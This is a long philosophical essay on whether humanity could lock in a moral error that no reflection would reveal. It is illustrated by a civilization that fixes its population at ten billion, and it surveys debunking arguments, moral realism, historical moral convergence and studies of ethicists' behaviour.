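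A dictatorship could be just as safe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano destroys agriculture and everyone dies. They think the regime's takeover did the worst of the damage. If the regime had stored enough food to survive the eruption, its future would have been less risky, but no one would say it had made humanity's future secure in Ord's sense.

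Ord's account also requires humanity to preserve its potential, by getting out of immediate danger, and then to protect that potential with lasting safeguards. This rules out the dictatorship. It also makes undetectable moral error relevant to security, because whether the ten billion have preserved their potential depends on whether the total view is true. Although their engineers can confirm that asteroids and plagues are no longer a threat, no one there can tell whether a world of ten billion people was the right thing to protect.

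A definition of security can exclude moral error by requiring only that humanity preserve any potential whose loss people could recognize. Under this definition, the world in Secret Lock-in is not secure, because its victims would recognize their loss as soon as they learned about the technology. The world of the ten billion is secure, because they know all the relevant facts and see no loss. But the definition has to specify whose recognition counts, because the visitor who accepts the total view thinks she can see exactly what the ten billion have lost.

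A purely descriptive requirement might avoid the problem. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have suggested to Greaves that a definition of existential catastrophe without evaluative terms could have advantages. A similar definition of security might require that no rule permanently stop humanity from using most of the resources within its reach. The ten billion could easily check that they fail this test. But they would ask why they should adopt it, and the natural answer appeals to something like the total view. As Greaves observes, people who replace evaluative terms with descriptive ones rely on their own beliefs about which cases are important.

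Under any threshold, some large errors also don't count as existential catastrophes. If a civilization fixed its population at 60% of what it could support, it would lose 40% of the possible value on the total view, which is not an existential catastrophe even if the threshold is a loss of one half. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that losses like this can matter more than existential risk. In one of its examples, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction this century but make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times, so the loss would outweigh the benefit. A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* suggests that the lock-ins that matter most may leave less than a tenth of the possible value, and so count as existential catastrophes. The small civilization would fit that suggestion, but a moral error need not be either tiny or enormous.

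### On track for a future that no one can identify

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill proposes a different goal. Humanity would first build a society that is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet describe that future. He calls such a society a "viatopia" and thinks people need a goal like this for the arrival of superintelligent AI. Attempts to design a perfect society have a bad record, and he doubts that solving urgent problems one at a time will be enough. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but there could be others.

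MacAskill suggests that things such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe are useful to a society whatever its aims. He would also want a viatopia to keep a wide range of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. He compares the idea to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

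Reaching a better position helps people correct a moral error only if they can recognize the error from there. The ten billion had abundance and safety, and they debated population openly for as long as anyone wished. If the total view is true and no human reflection would reveal it, they could have made their mistake with everything MacAskill recommends already in place. Forethought notes elsewhere that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight. But engineers can see when an aircraft crashes, while nothing that happens to the ten billion would ever show them that their theory of population was wrong.

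Perhaps a society is on track if it is likely to reach a near-best future, whatever the reason. A people who loved exploring and wanted large families might grow a hundredfold without accepting the total view. They would be in a viatopia if the total view were true, but no one could know this or have chosen their way of life because it led to the best future. Alternatively, "on track" might mean only that a society has good ways of making decisions. The small civilization could then have been a viatopia until it passed its rule, even though its good decision-making led it to a future worth 1% of what was possible.

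The definition of "near-best" complicates this. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go for humanity. Suppose the total view is true, but humans are so strongly disposed to reject it that the population has less than a one in ten thousand chance of ever growing. Then even the 99.99th percentile is a future with ten billion people. The small civilization would be as good as the best feasible future, so it would count as near-best despite losing 99% of what its resources could have supported.

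Viatopia is still a useful goal, because many moral errors are easier to correct. Open debate gives people a chance to find flaws that earlier thinkers overlooked, and a society that protects debate is less likely to suppress the truth. Bostrom goes further and wants humanity to preserve and, ideally, improve its ability to recognize value, since people may be deeply confused about what is valuable. He hopes for far greater intelligence and sounder judgment, without values becoming corrupted in the process. Minds like that might see what no present human could, provided that nobody had already made the population rule permanent. But if no possible mind could discover the truth about population, improving people's judgment would not bring them any closer to it.

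Bostrom also imagines a fully reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. He says that even if everyone agreed on a future, it could be dismally flawed despite seeming the most desirable when they chose it. His worry makes sense even if they would regret the wish a century later. The ten billion are like people who made such a wish and never came to regret it.

### A standard and a test

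The main argument for the expected-value definition is that people need a definition they can use. Suppose a government sets up an agency to prevent existential catastrophes and adopts the actual-value definition in its charter. This would work for many threats. Bostrom compares existential risk to democracy, a partly evaluative concept that still has many clear cases, such as the fact that a black hole is not a democracy. Without settling population ethics, officials could track asteroids and try to prevent a future in which a few miserable people live in a ruined ecosystem. But if someone proposed the population rule, the charter's only guidance would be to block it if the total view were true. If officials could not find out whether it was, they would have to rely on their own credences, which they would do under the expected-value definition anyway.

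Defenders of the actual-value definition can reply that a standard doesn't have to provide a way to check whether it has been met. A murderer who leaves no evidence is still guilty, even though a jury should convict him only if the evidence proves his guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the law redefined guilt as whatever a properly instructed jury would find, there would be no independent fact for the jury to be right about. Similarly, a credence of 0.3 in the total view is a credence that the view is true, and changing people's credences doesn't change whether it is true.

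The expected-value definition can make whether something is an existential catastrophe depend on the wrong thing. Suppose the ten billion's evidence first supports a credence of 0.6 in the total view. Then a philosopher publishes a mistaken argument that no one can answer, and their evidence supports only 0.4. With the threshold at one half, passing the rule would be an existential catastrophe before the argument appeared but not afterwards, although the same people would live the same lives in both cases. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities to people's actual ones to avoid a similar problem, since a bad day or a tingle in someone's finger might make him pessimistic about humanity without being a catastrophe. Evidential probabilities don't change for reasons like these, but a misleading argument can still change them.

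The comparison with guilt also shows the limits of the actual-value definition. Courts use rules of evidence because guilty people are more likely than innocent people to leave evidence against themselves. If evidence had nothing to do with guilt, some defendants would still be guilty, but trials would be pointless. Evidence also helps people judge whether a dictatorship that seems permanent will last. They can't be certain, but they can study its weapons and succession laws and make a better guess. The ten billion have nothing comparable to study when a moral truth is beyond human reflection. A realist can still say that their rule was a catastrophe, just as a murder without evidence is still a murder, but she cannot defend the standard to them by pointing to a test that would bring their judgments closer to it.

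## Whether moral inquiry can track facts that cause nothing

Courts can rely on evidence because crimes leave traces, but most non-naturalists think moral facts have no effects. On their view, a burn causes blisters and screams, but its badness is a further fact that doesn't cause anything, including anyone's belief that burns are bad. If so, it is hard to see how moral beliefs could be a guide to moral facts, and the people of the small civilization may be no worse placed than anyone else to discover them.

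A fact doesn't have to cause a belief for the belief to count as knowledge. Werner (2016), in *Seeing Right from Wrong*, discusses Dmitri Mendeleev, who predicted the element germanium from a gap in his periodic table before anyone had found it. The philosopher Colin Cheyne thinks Mendeleev did not know that germanium existed, because no germanium had helped to cause his belief. Werner replies that Mendeleev could have known with enough other evidence from chemistry. But the structure of atoms still linked his belief to the fact, since it explains both the gap in the table and the element that fills it. A moral realist likewise needs something to link moral beliefs to moral facts.

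### The Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street asks what could link people's values to moral facts, given how people came to have those values. A creature that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would die early or kill its young, and so would not pass on its outlook. Natural selection favored creatures that were inclined to protect themselves, care for their offspring and repay help. Chimpanzees seem to have similar tendencies, and people across cultures make judgments that match them, for example that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers.

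Street argues that selection shaped people's unreflective tendencies, which then influenced the judgments they made once they could talk and reason. She does not claim that genes determine anyone's considered opinions. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might have felt called upon to kill other men's children, and women might not have held it against them. People who reflected on those feelings would have reached a very different morality. Street admits that the biology is speculative, and says only what would follow if it is roughly right.

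A moral realist has to say whether natural selection, which shaped our values, had anything to do with the independent moral truth. If it did not, holding those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could have arrived at the truth only by luck, and since there are so many possible sets of values, most of our moral judgments are probably false. Street argues that reflection would not correct this, because people can test their moral judgments only against other moral judgments, which selection would have distorted too.

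Street treats the "tracking account", on which selection favored ancestors who could grasp moral truths, as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgment was true. This explanation does not rely on moral truths. It is also clearer, because an animal obviously benefits from noticing a fire or a predator, but an irreducibly moral truth cannot physically harm it. And it explains judgments that many people now consider mistaken, such as that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group, which the tracking account cannot explain by saying that they are true.

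Artiga argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015) that the three main objections to a tracking relation fail. Even if he is right, it is hard to see what anyone's ancestors would have gained by tracking moral truths about populations of a trillion.

A realist might say that moral insight is a by-product of other abilities, just as humans can do astrophysics even though it never helped their ancestors survive. Street replies that astrophysics extends more basic abilities to model the physical world, which selection did favor. Moral insight would likewise have to extend a more basic ability to grasp moral truths, and the realist would still have to explain the origin of that ability. Calling it a fluke would be as implausible as saying that the human eye appeared as a side effect of something unrelated.

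Assuming that moral facts have effects doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose goodness is a natural property, as some realists think. Total and average welfare both have effects, and the ten billion can measure them as accurately as they like, but they still need to know which one is goodness. Street points out that these realists would settle such questions by relying on the moral judgments people already make, so the dilemma applies to those judgments too.

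Realists often appeal to pain. Street notes that some patients who take certain drugs report feeling the same sensation as before but no longer minding it. If pain is only the sensation, it is not obviously bad for someone who has come to enjoy it. If pain also requires minding the sensation, its badness seems to depend on an attitude. A realist can accept the second description and add that a sensation someone minds is bad for them whatever anyone believes about it. That may give people a little moral knowledge. The ten billion could use it to conclude that they should treat burns, but not to decide whether to have more children.

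### Giving up realism or giving up confidence

Street takes the dilemma to be a reason to reject realism. She finds it far-fetched that most of our moral judgments are false, so she thinks a theory that implies this is probably false. On her own view, moral truth depends on attitudes that selection helped to shape, so selection's influence is harmless. But a convinced realist could instead accept that most of our moral judgments are false.

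Suppose someone gives realism a credence of 50%. She thinks our moral judgments have a 1% chance of being mostly right if realism is true and a 99% chance if it is false. If she can take it as given that they are mostly right, her credence in realism should fall to 1%. If she can't, it stays at 50%, and she should think our moral judgments are as likely as not to be mostly wrong. Which response is reasonable depends on whether she may rely on her moral judgments before deciding whether realism is true.

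A realist who gives up confidence in her moral beliefs has a strong case for undetectable error, because the dilemma supplies the premise about luck that the independence argument needed. If moral facts neither cause nor otherwise explain anything about what minds believe, then even a mind built to find the total view obvious would be right only by accident, and no possible mind could know which view was true. The realist can then say that the ten billion may well be wrong about population, but she has no better reason to think so than to think that she is wrong herself.

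### Robots that have to guess

Carlsmith uses another robot with an envelope to argue that non-naturalists have no way to know the moral facts. Rosie wakes up in a simulation, wanting to maximize whatever an envelope says is good. The envelope is on the desk of her creator, Eccentric Ed, outside the simulation. Nobody has opened it or knows what process determined its contents. Ed tells Rosie that he chose her intuitions by asking Angela Merkel what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel oddly associates apple pie with helium, so helium seems wonderful to Rosie. In a hundred simulated years, Ed will open the envelope and tell her how well she did.

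Carlsmith thinks Rosie has no idea what the envelope says. Merkel's associations have no connection with its contents, so intuitions based on them are no evidence of what it says. If Rosie makes her intuitions more coherent, she will only become a more coherent maximizer of helium. If she ignores them and relies on pure logic, she will have almost nothing to reason from.

The analogy compares the envelope's contents to the moral facts, Rosie's love of helium to our moral intuitions, and Merkel's associations to evolution and culture. In both cases, nothing connects the process that produced the intuitions to the facts they are supposed to be about. The argument would work with any history that lacks such a connection, not just an evolutionary one. Carlsmith adds that if goodness moved from happiness to eating bricks, non-naturalists would have to admit that nobody would notice.

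A realist can point out that Rosie's envelope could have said anything, whereas basic moral truths could not have been different. Carlsmith answers with the billionth digit of pi, which could not have been different either. If Rosie feels that it is nine only because nine reminds Merkel of apple pie, her feeling is still worthless as evidence. Another difference is that Ed has seen Rosie's envelope, so his word is some evidence that it exists. Carlsmith therefore introduces Robby, whose envelope is in a parallel world that no one can ever reach. Robby believes in it only because Merkel associated that sort of belief with strawberry jam. Carlsmith thinks non-naturalists are more like Robby, and should doubt that the kind of moral facts they describe exist.

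One possible answer is that people believe some moral truths *because* they are true, much as mathematicians believe there is no largest prime because there isn't one. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have argued that evolution cannot explain the principle of universal benevolence the way it explains more selfish principles, which may suggest that people recognized its truth through reason. Werner argues that people perceive moral properties and could do so even if those properties cause nothing. Carlsmith thinks a realist who wants moral knowledge needs some view like this, but warns that it is scientifically risky. If moral truth helps explain what people believe, it should also help predict what they and other minds will believe.

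### Enoch's third factor

Enoch thinks realists can explain why moral beliefs match moral facts even if neither affects the other. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), he calls this a "pre-established harmony" explanation. It relies on a third factor linked to both the beliefs and the facts:

1. Selection favored beliefs that helped people to survive and reproduce.
2. Survival, or whatever else selection aims at, is at least somewhat good.
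3. So selection pushed people towards valuing something that really is good, and many of their moral beliefs are roughly true.

Carlsmith accepts that a third factor can sometimes explain why beliefs match facts that don't cause them. Suppose a witch throws a dart at the periodic table, writes the element it hits in Rosie's envelope, and shapes Rosie's intuitions by making Merkel associate the same element with apple pie. If Rosie knows all this, her love of helium is excellent evidence that helium is the element in the envelope. But the witch affects both the envelope and the intuitions, while nothing in evolution made survival good, so Enoch has to assume that survival is good.

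Step 2 is itself a moral belief, so the argument is circular if it is meant to persuade someone who doubts all moral beliefs. But it can serve a more modest purpose, which is to show a realist who already trusts her moral beliefs that she can explain their accuracy without contradicting herself. However, Rosie could do the same by announcing that the envelope loves helium and that Merkel's associations therefore led her to the truth. Andreas Mogensen complains that Enoch has only moved the coincidence elsewhere. Enoch admits that some of the miracle remains and that this makes realism less plausible, but he considers that acceptable.

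Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to defend realism without relying on a moral premise. He argues that whether a certain normative claim is true or false, realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma. He concludes that the dilemma gives them nothing new to worry about. This may be a good defense of realism, but someone who wants to know whether her values are correct still has to find out whether the claim is true.

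Whether the small civilization has done well depends on the choice of third factor. If survival is good, its ten billion people have done very well by surviving for a billion years, but if reproductive success is good, their rule against having more descendants looks like a mistake. Enoch leaves open which of these is good because he needs only a rough match between beliefs and facts. But a rough match doesn't help people choose between the total view and the average view, since both are compatible with survival and relief from pain being good.

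### Whether moral beliefs could easily have been false

Clarke-Doane doubts that moral knowledge settles what to do, but he is much less worried about moral knowledge itself. His *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* (2015) separates the challenge of arguing for our moral beliefs from that of explaining why they are reliable. He thinks debunkers confuse the two when they assume that our beliefs can be reliable only if the facts help to explain those beliefs.

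*Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras, 2019) examines the principle that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives some reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or that it is safe. A belief is sensitive if people would not have held it had it been false, and safe if they could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief that is neither sensitive nor safe.

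The principle seems to protect moral realists. If basic moral truths could not have been different, there is no possible situation in which people believe "pain is bad" and it is false, so the belief is trivially sensitive. And if people could not easily have had different moral beliefs, their true ones are also safe. Evolution may help meet this second condition, since a species that did not mind injury would not have survived long. So learning where these beliefs came from gives no reason to doubt that they are sensitive or safe.

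Unlike Enoch's, this reply doesn't depend on a particular moral premise, but it cannot show that any moral belief is true. A false belief that people were bound to hold is not safe, yet to the people who hold it, it looks the same as a true one. Carlsmith imagines that the simulation would not run unless Rosie loved helium. If the envelope happens to favor helium, she could not easily have been wrong. He still thinks she should doubt her intuitions, because their stability has nothing to do with what is in the envelope.

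Carlsmith's example suggests that the principle is false, and other critics agree. *Debunking Epistemic Achievement and Undermining Defeat* (2022) argues that if knowledge is an achievement, people can learn something that undermines a belief without gaining any reason to doubt that it is sensitive or safe. If Rosie is right about helium, for example, she deserves little credit for it. Korman and Locke's *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (2020) rejects a family of replies, including Enoch's and Clarke-Doane's, that try to defend the reliability of moral beliefs while assuming as little as possible about what explains what.

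In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane objects that if debunking arguments undermine moral beliefs, they undermine mathematical ones as well. But even if his principle is correct, it does little to defend our beliefs about population ethics. Capable people who know the same arguments disagree about the total view, and many of them could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. Their beliefs about it are therefore unsafe, even if true.

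Lock-in could make a true moral belief safe without improving anyone's judgment. Once the small civilization teaches every child to reject the total view and ensures that no one will ever change their mind, its people could no longer easily believe otherwise. Their belief would then be safe if it is true, even though nobody has learned anything about population ethics. The same measures would make the mistake permanent if the belief is false.

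### What a debunker has to assume

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Katia Vavova asks how a debunker gets from the claim that evolution influenced our moral beliefs to the conclusion that we should give them up. One principle that might support this step is that people shouldn't hold a belief unless they have good reason to think it true. Street supports the principle with the case of someone who believes Hayes was the twentieth president of the United States because a hypnotist put the idea in her head. Hypnotists have no particular interest in teaching history, so once she learns where her belief came from, she should drop it.

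Street argues that defending our moral beliefs by assuming that some of them are true begs the question, so a good reason to trust them has to be independent of all of them. Vavova replies that by this standard nobody could trust their senses. People can check their eyes against their ears, but if they set aside everything they have learned through any of their senses, including the evidence for evolution, they have nothing left to check with. The principle leads to doubt about nearly everything, and the argument no longer depends on evolution.

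On a more modest principle, people should give up a belief if they have good reason to think it mistaken. Vavova thinks debunkers cannot show this without making moral assumptions. To argue that evolution led people away from the moral truth, debunkers have to compare the moral beliefs it produced with the truth. If they can assume that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children, those beliefs seem fairly accurate. Without any moral assumptions, they can't tell how accurate the beliefs are.

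Vavova's own argument is not circular, because she doesn't assume that any moral belief is true. But having no reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken isn't a reason to think they are right. Her argument may be enough for someone who wants to go on believing that cruelty is wrong. It is much less reassuring to a civilization that is about to fix its population for a billion years and has to decide how likely its theory of population is to be true.

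Debunkers can also argue that we have more reason to trust our senses than our moral intuitions. Carlsmith points out that once people trust their senses provisionally, they can learn how ears detect sound and why hearing helped their ancestors. Selim Berker doubts that this kind of support is worth much. He imagines a history book of unknown origin that includes a story about people carefully checking such books and destroying the inaccurate ones. The story gives readers no reason to trust the book. Carlsmith agrees that the story may add nothing, but compares this book with one whose text reveals that a king's monkey wrote it by jumping on pens. A reader should trust the second book less, and Carlsmith thinks the history of our moral intuitions is more like that of the second book.

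Dogramaci (2022) disagrees, arguing that, as far as philosophy can show, evolution can explain the reliability of our moral judgments as well as it explains the reliability of perception. Even if that is true of everyday morality, our moral judgments about population size could still be in doubt. Koon (2021) reports in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* that recent work suggests the moral sense evolved chiefly to promote cooperation within small tribes. People in those tribes often had to judge whether someone had kept a promise, but they never had to choose between ten billion lives and a trillion.

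### What more time and intelligence would add

Whether a civilization should expect to correct its values by thinking longer depends on how much information its intuitions carry. Suppose people want to decide between the total view, T, and the average view, A, and let I stand for all their intuitions. By Bayes' theorem:

P(T | I) / P(A | I) = P(T) / P(A) × P(I | T) / P(I | A)

The last fraction is the probability that people would have these intuitions if the total view were true, divided by the probability that they would have them if the average view were true. If evolution and culture would have produced the same intuitions either way, the fraction is 1. Someone who started with a credence of 0.3 in the total view should then stay at 0.3 after considering every intuition anyone has ever had. A million years of reasoning about the intuitions can't change this, because the conclusions would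 depend only on the intuitions and on facts that favor neither view.

Logic would still help a little. If there were ten equally likely theories of population and reflection showed that four of them contradicted themselves, the chance of picking the true one would rise from 1 in 10 to 1 in 6, but no further. The impossibility theorems of population ethics wouldn't help. They show that every theory conflicts with some attractive principle, but this counts against a theory only if a principle's attractiveness is evidence that it is true. Greater intelligence would let the ten billion discover these conflicts sooner but not resolve them.

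Moral intuitions that are only slightly reliable could still be very informative when combined. Suppose each person's intuition about the total view has a 51% chance of being right. One intuition is almost worthless as evidence, but if ten thousand people formed theirs independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. More time would then be valuable, because people could collect more intuitions, remove obvious biases and work out which intuitions were reliable.

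But human intuitions are far from independent. If all ten thousand people inherited the same intuition from the same ancestors, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the majority would be right only 51% of the time. The information also has to be about the right question. Carlsmith points out that if the envelope favored oxygen, Rosie's love of helium would be amazingly close, given everything she might have valued, but making her intuitions more coherent would still not lead her from helium to oxygen. Similarly, the ten billion might be right about pain, promises and survival and still have nothing to lead them from the average view to the total view.

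If intuitions carry some information, the small civilization might learn more from a few minds with a different history than from another million years of debate among its own people. Those minds would make errors too, but probably not all the same ones. But if moral facts explain nothing about what any mind believes, the intuitions of those minds would be as uninformative as everyone else's.

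## Whether well-informed, reflective people would agree and act on what they found

If minds with different histories thought about population ethics separately and all came to accept the total view, their agreement would be some evidence that it was true. Nobody can run this test, but history gives some evidence about whether reflective people come to agree, and a few studies have examined whether people act on their moral conclusions.

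Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether, barring obstacles such as extinction or an early lock-in, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and act on it. Some readers of its drafts were so confident of this that they expected a good outcome even under a global dictator, who they thought would eventually discover what was valuable and want to promote it. Forethought thinks such widespread agreement is unlikely.

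### Agreement that nothing has tested yet

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disagreements are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, only because they expect it to have different consequences. So it can seem that everyone already shares roughly the same values.

But health is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that what matters is getting what you want can both support building a hospital. Forethought expects them to disagree once technology has cured the diseases and can redesign minds. The first might then want to create beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, and the second would see little point in them. Similarly, supporters of the total view and the average view could work together for centuries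 to end poverty, and find out how much they disagree only when they have to decide how many people there should be.

Social pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot will still be close together after ten meters, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought models moral views as drifting at random from a common starting point. The expected distance between two views then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. The model leaves out any pull towards the truth, so it can't rule one out, but it does show that views could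 be close together today without one.

### What growing agreement is evidence of

Moral views in many countries have moved in the same direction over the past few centuries. This encourages Smith, who thinks there are moral truths only if fully rational people would agree. Hassan quotes Smith's argument that moral debate has removed deep disagreements before, and that the best explanation is convergence on moral truths that are far from obvious. The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a similar argument for moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. He points to the worldwide decline of slavery, torture and conquest, and to the spread of democracy and women's suffrage. In his view, people gradually overcame the biases that had kept them from seeing that slavery was unjust. Otherwise, he thinks, it would be a strange coincidence that so many societies changed so many practices in the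 same direction.

Hassan replies that people can come to agree without anyone having recognized a good reason. Audiences give in to eloquent or attractive speakers, and they are afraid to stand out. In an experiment from the 1930s, people in a dark room saw a spot of light that seemed to move, and at first they disagreed widely about how it moved. Their answers became more alike once they had to give them in a group. Rulers have also encouraged agreement, for example by taxing people who did not share their religion. And a community may care more about having a shared rule than about which rule it is, just as a football team needs matching shirts but not any particular color.

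These explanations work better for a single society than for a worldwide trend. Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the changes behind Huemer's coincidence were not independent. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality influenced one another, and colonies that won independence inspired others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together, just after a world war had given them all the same reasons to want one. Many countries were also becoming richer and more industrial, and faced similar problems in getting strangers to cooperate.

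Hopster thinks reasoning mattered too, mainly because people want to treat like cases alike. A vegetarian might ask a friend who condemns dog fighting what makes factory farming any better. The friend can notice the conflict between her views without detecting any independent moral truth. But she could also resolve it by deciding that dog fighting is acceptable, and Hopster admits that the demand for consistency has sometimes led societies to care about fewer people. A realist will say that most people keep condemning dog fighting because they can see that cruelty is bad, but Hopster can attribute this to their sympathy for dogs.

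Slavery is a difficult case for both sides. Hopster cites historical work by Nigel Pleasants, who found that people had questioned the morality of slavery well before abolitionists began to win. Abolitionists won once wage labor had become a practical alternative. Hopster concludes that the change depended on economic conditions as well as moral insight. A realist can accept this and say that people had the insight early but acted on it only when economic conditions allowed it. This would preserve the claim that people can discover moral truths, but it would also mean that discovering them is not enough to make people act on them.

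Huemer complains that anti-realists can't have it both ways, because if moral disagreement is evidence against realism, agreement must be evidence for it. Hassan rejects this, but Huemer is right that if one outcome lowers the probability of a hypothesis, the opposite outcome has to raise it. What Hassan's explanations affect is how much it rises. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 that moral inquiry tracks the truth. You think people would come to agree with probability 0.8 if it does, and with probability 0.6 if it doesn't, since trade and social pressure would often make them agree anyway. If they do agree, your credence should become

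0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

If they go on disagreeing, your credence should fall to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.33. With these invented numbers, disagreement changes your credence more than agreement does. Agreement would be much better evidence if it came from civilizations that had never met. If the chance that they would agree without tracking the truth were only 0.1, their agreement would raise your credence to about 0.89.

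It is also easy to mistake change for progress. Forethought borrows an image from Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends spread out along a beach at sunset each see a line of glints on the water pointing straight at them. Similarly, people who judge history by modern values will find that it has been heading towards modern values. Someone who accepts the total view might see the last two centuries differently, because families have become much smaller. If American women had kept having at least four children on average, the United States would now have over a billion people. On the total view, humanity has already taken a step towards the small civilization, and hardly anyone counts this as a moral failure.

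### Mistakes that somebody found

Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that nearly every past society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought were right. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams, who assumes that moral realism is true, thinks it would be naive to suppose that ours is the first society without such blind spots.

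This is a good argument that people today are making serious moral mistakes. But its examples can only be mistakes that someone later recognized, and the list would look the same whether or not there were other mistakes that no one could ever recognize. The argument therefore supports the idea that the ten billion have overlooked something their descendants or a visitor could point out to them, but not the idea that their mistake would survive ideal reflection.

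Evan Williams has another argument that doesn't depend on past errors. A society could be badly wrong about animals, abortion, prisons, foreign poverty, its duties to future people and much else. If you are 95% sure that it is right about each of fifteen independent issues, the chance that it is right about all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. But the issues may not be independent, and if people who are right about one are always right about the rest, the chance stays at 95%. People can already describe and argue about these possible mistakes. The ten billion can describe theirs too, and have argued about it at length, so people may be able to state a possible error without being able to recognize that it is one.

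### Better advice

Superintelligent AI advisers could correct people's factual errors and point out flaws in their reasoning. They could also show each person where millions of years of reflection would lead, from many different starting points. If bad information and careless thinking cause most moral disagreement, advice like this should remove most of it. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia* suggests that people disagree about what is best because humanity hasn't thought it through carefully.

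Forethought agrees that advisers would help, but points out that people with different starting points, or different ideas about how to reflect, could diverge in their views without making any mistakes.

Some people might also understand the advice and ignore it. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present but suspect that, after countless years of reflection, you would no longer see any justification for putting your partner's interests ahead of a stranger's. You would probably buy the present anyway, and an explanation from your more reflective self might not change your mind. Many people would say that you are right to buy it, and that reflection had only made your future self colder. The ten billion could say the same about an adviser who told them to enlarge their population, although their choice would set policy for a billion years.

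Forethought thinks very different minds would agree only if something about the world drew them towards the same view. Perhaps the arguments for the correct view are much stronger than any others, or perhaps having a good experience inclines whoever has it to believe that it is good. The second idea might explain how humans, aliens and AI systems could all come to value happiness. But it would do little to help the small civilization recognize its error, because its people already value their own happiness, and none of them can experience the difference between ten billion happy lives and a trillion.

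### Believing the truth and wanting to act on it

If moral realism is true, there is at least one correct view for everyone to find, so Forethought thinks people are more likely to end up with the same true beliefs. But an independent moral truth may have little to do with what people already want. Forethought expects that most people would find it very weird, or even alien, and might not care to act on it.

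If subjectivism is true, morality is much closer to what each person wants, but different people are less likely to agree. Even two people who wanted to maximize pleasure would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was the most pleasant, and on what kind of brain or computer could produce it most efficiently. Forethought compares this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

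People may be unlikely to both agree on the moral truth and act on it, whether realism or subjectivism is true. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 60% chance of agreeing if realism is true and a 20% chance of acting on the truth once they agree, and that these chances are 10% and 90% if subjectivism is true. The chance that they do both is then 12% on realism and 9% on subjectivism.

A realist might object that people would also struggle to discover a moral truth so alien to them. If they can discover it only because evolution gave them values that roughly match it, then it can't be very alien, and acting on it shouldn't be so difficult. Forethought's pessimism about motivation therefore applies best if people can reason their way to conclusions far from where they began, as mathematicians do. The total view might be an example, since it starts from the ordinary thought that happiness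 is good and leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

### What ethics professors do

Studying ethics professors is one way to test whether moral reflection changes behavior. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) write that reflection might make people behave better, have no effect, or merely help them justify what they were going to do anyway. It might also lead them to moral truths that don't change how they act, which would be a small real-life example of motivational inertness.

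In 2009 they sent surveys to 980 professors at universities in five American states, and 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The researchers asked how good or bad it was to do various things, such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother, and then whether the professors did these things themselves. For some questions, the researchers could compare the answers with direct evidence of what the professors had done.

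The ethicists had stricter views on some issues. Sixty percent of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other departments. But the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported eating meat at their previous evening meal, and the ethicists did not behave significantly better on any of the issues. Of the three groups, the ethicists' behavior matched their stated views most closely on voting and least closely on giving to charity. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, a summary of their work, Schwitzgebel and Rust say that ethicists on average behave no differently from other professors.

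Researchers later surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found much the same, except that the ethicists there were more likely to be vegetarian. This difference may not show that the arguments had an effect, because people who are already troubled by eating meat may be more likely to go into ethics. Likewise, training could have improved the American ethicists' behavior without showing up in the results, if they would otherwise have behaved worse than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust have to assume that ethicists and their colleagues are alike apart from the training.

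An experiment can avoid this problem. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,143 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, joined a 50-minute discussion and could watch a video. The researchers then examined receipts from campus restaurants. Before the classes, 52% of the larger food purchases in each group included meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% among students who had studied eating meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

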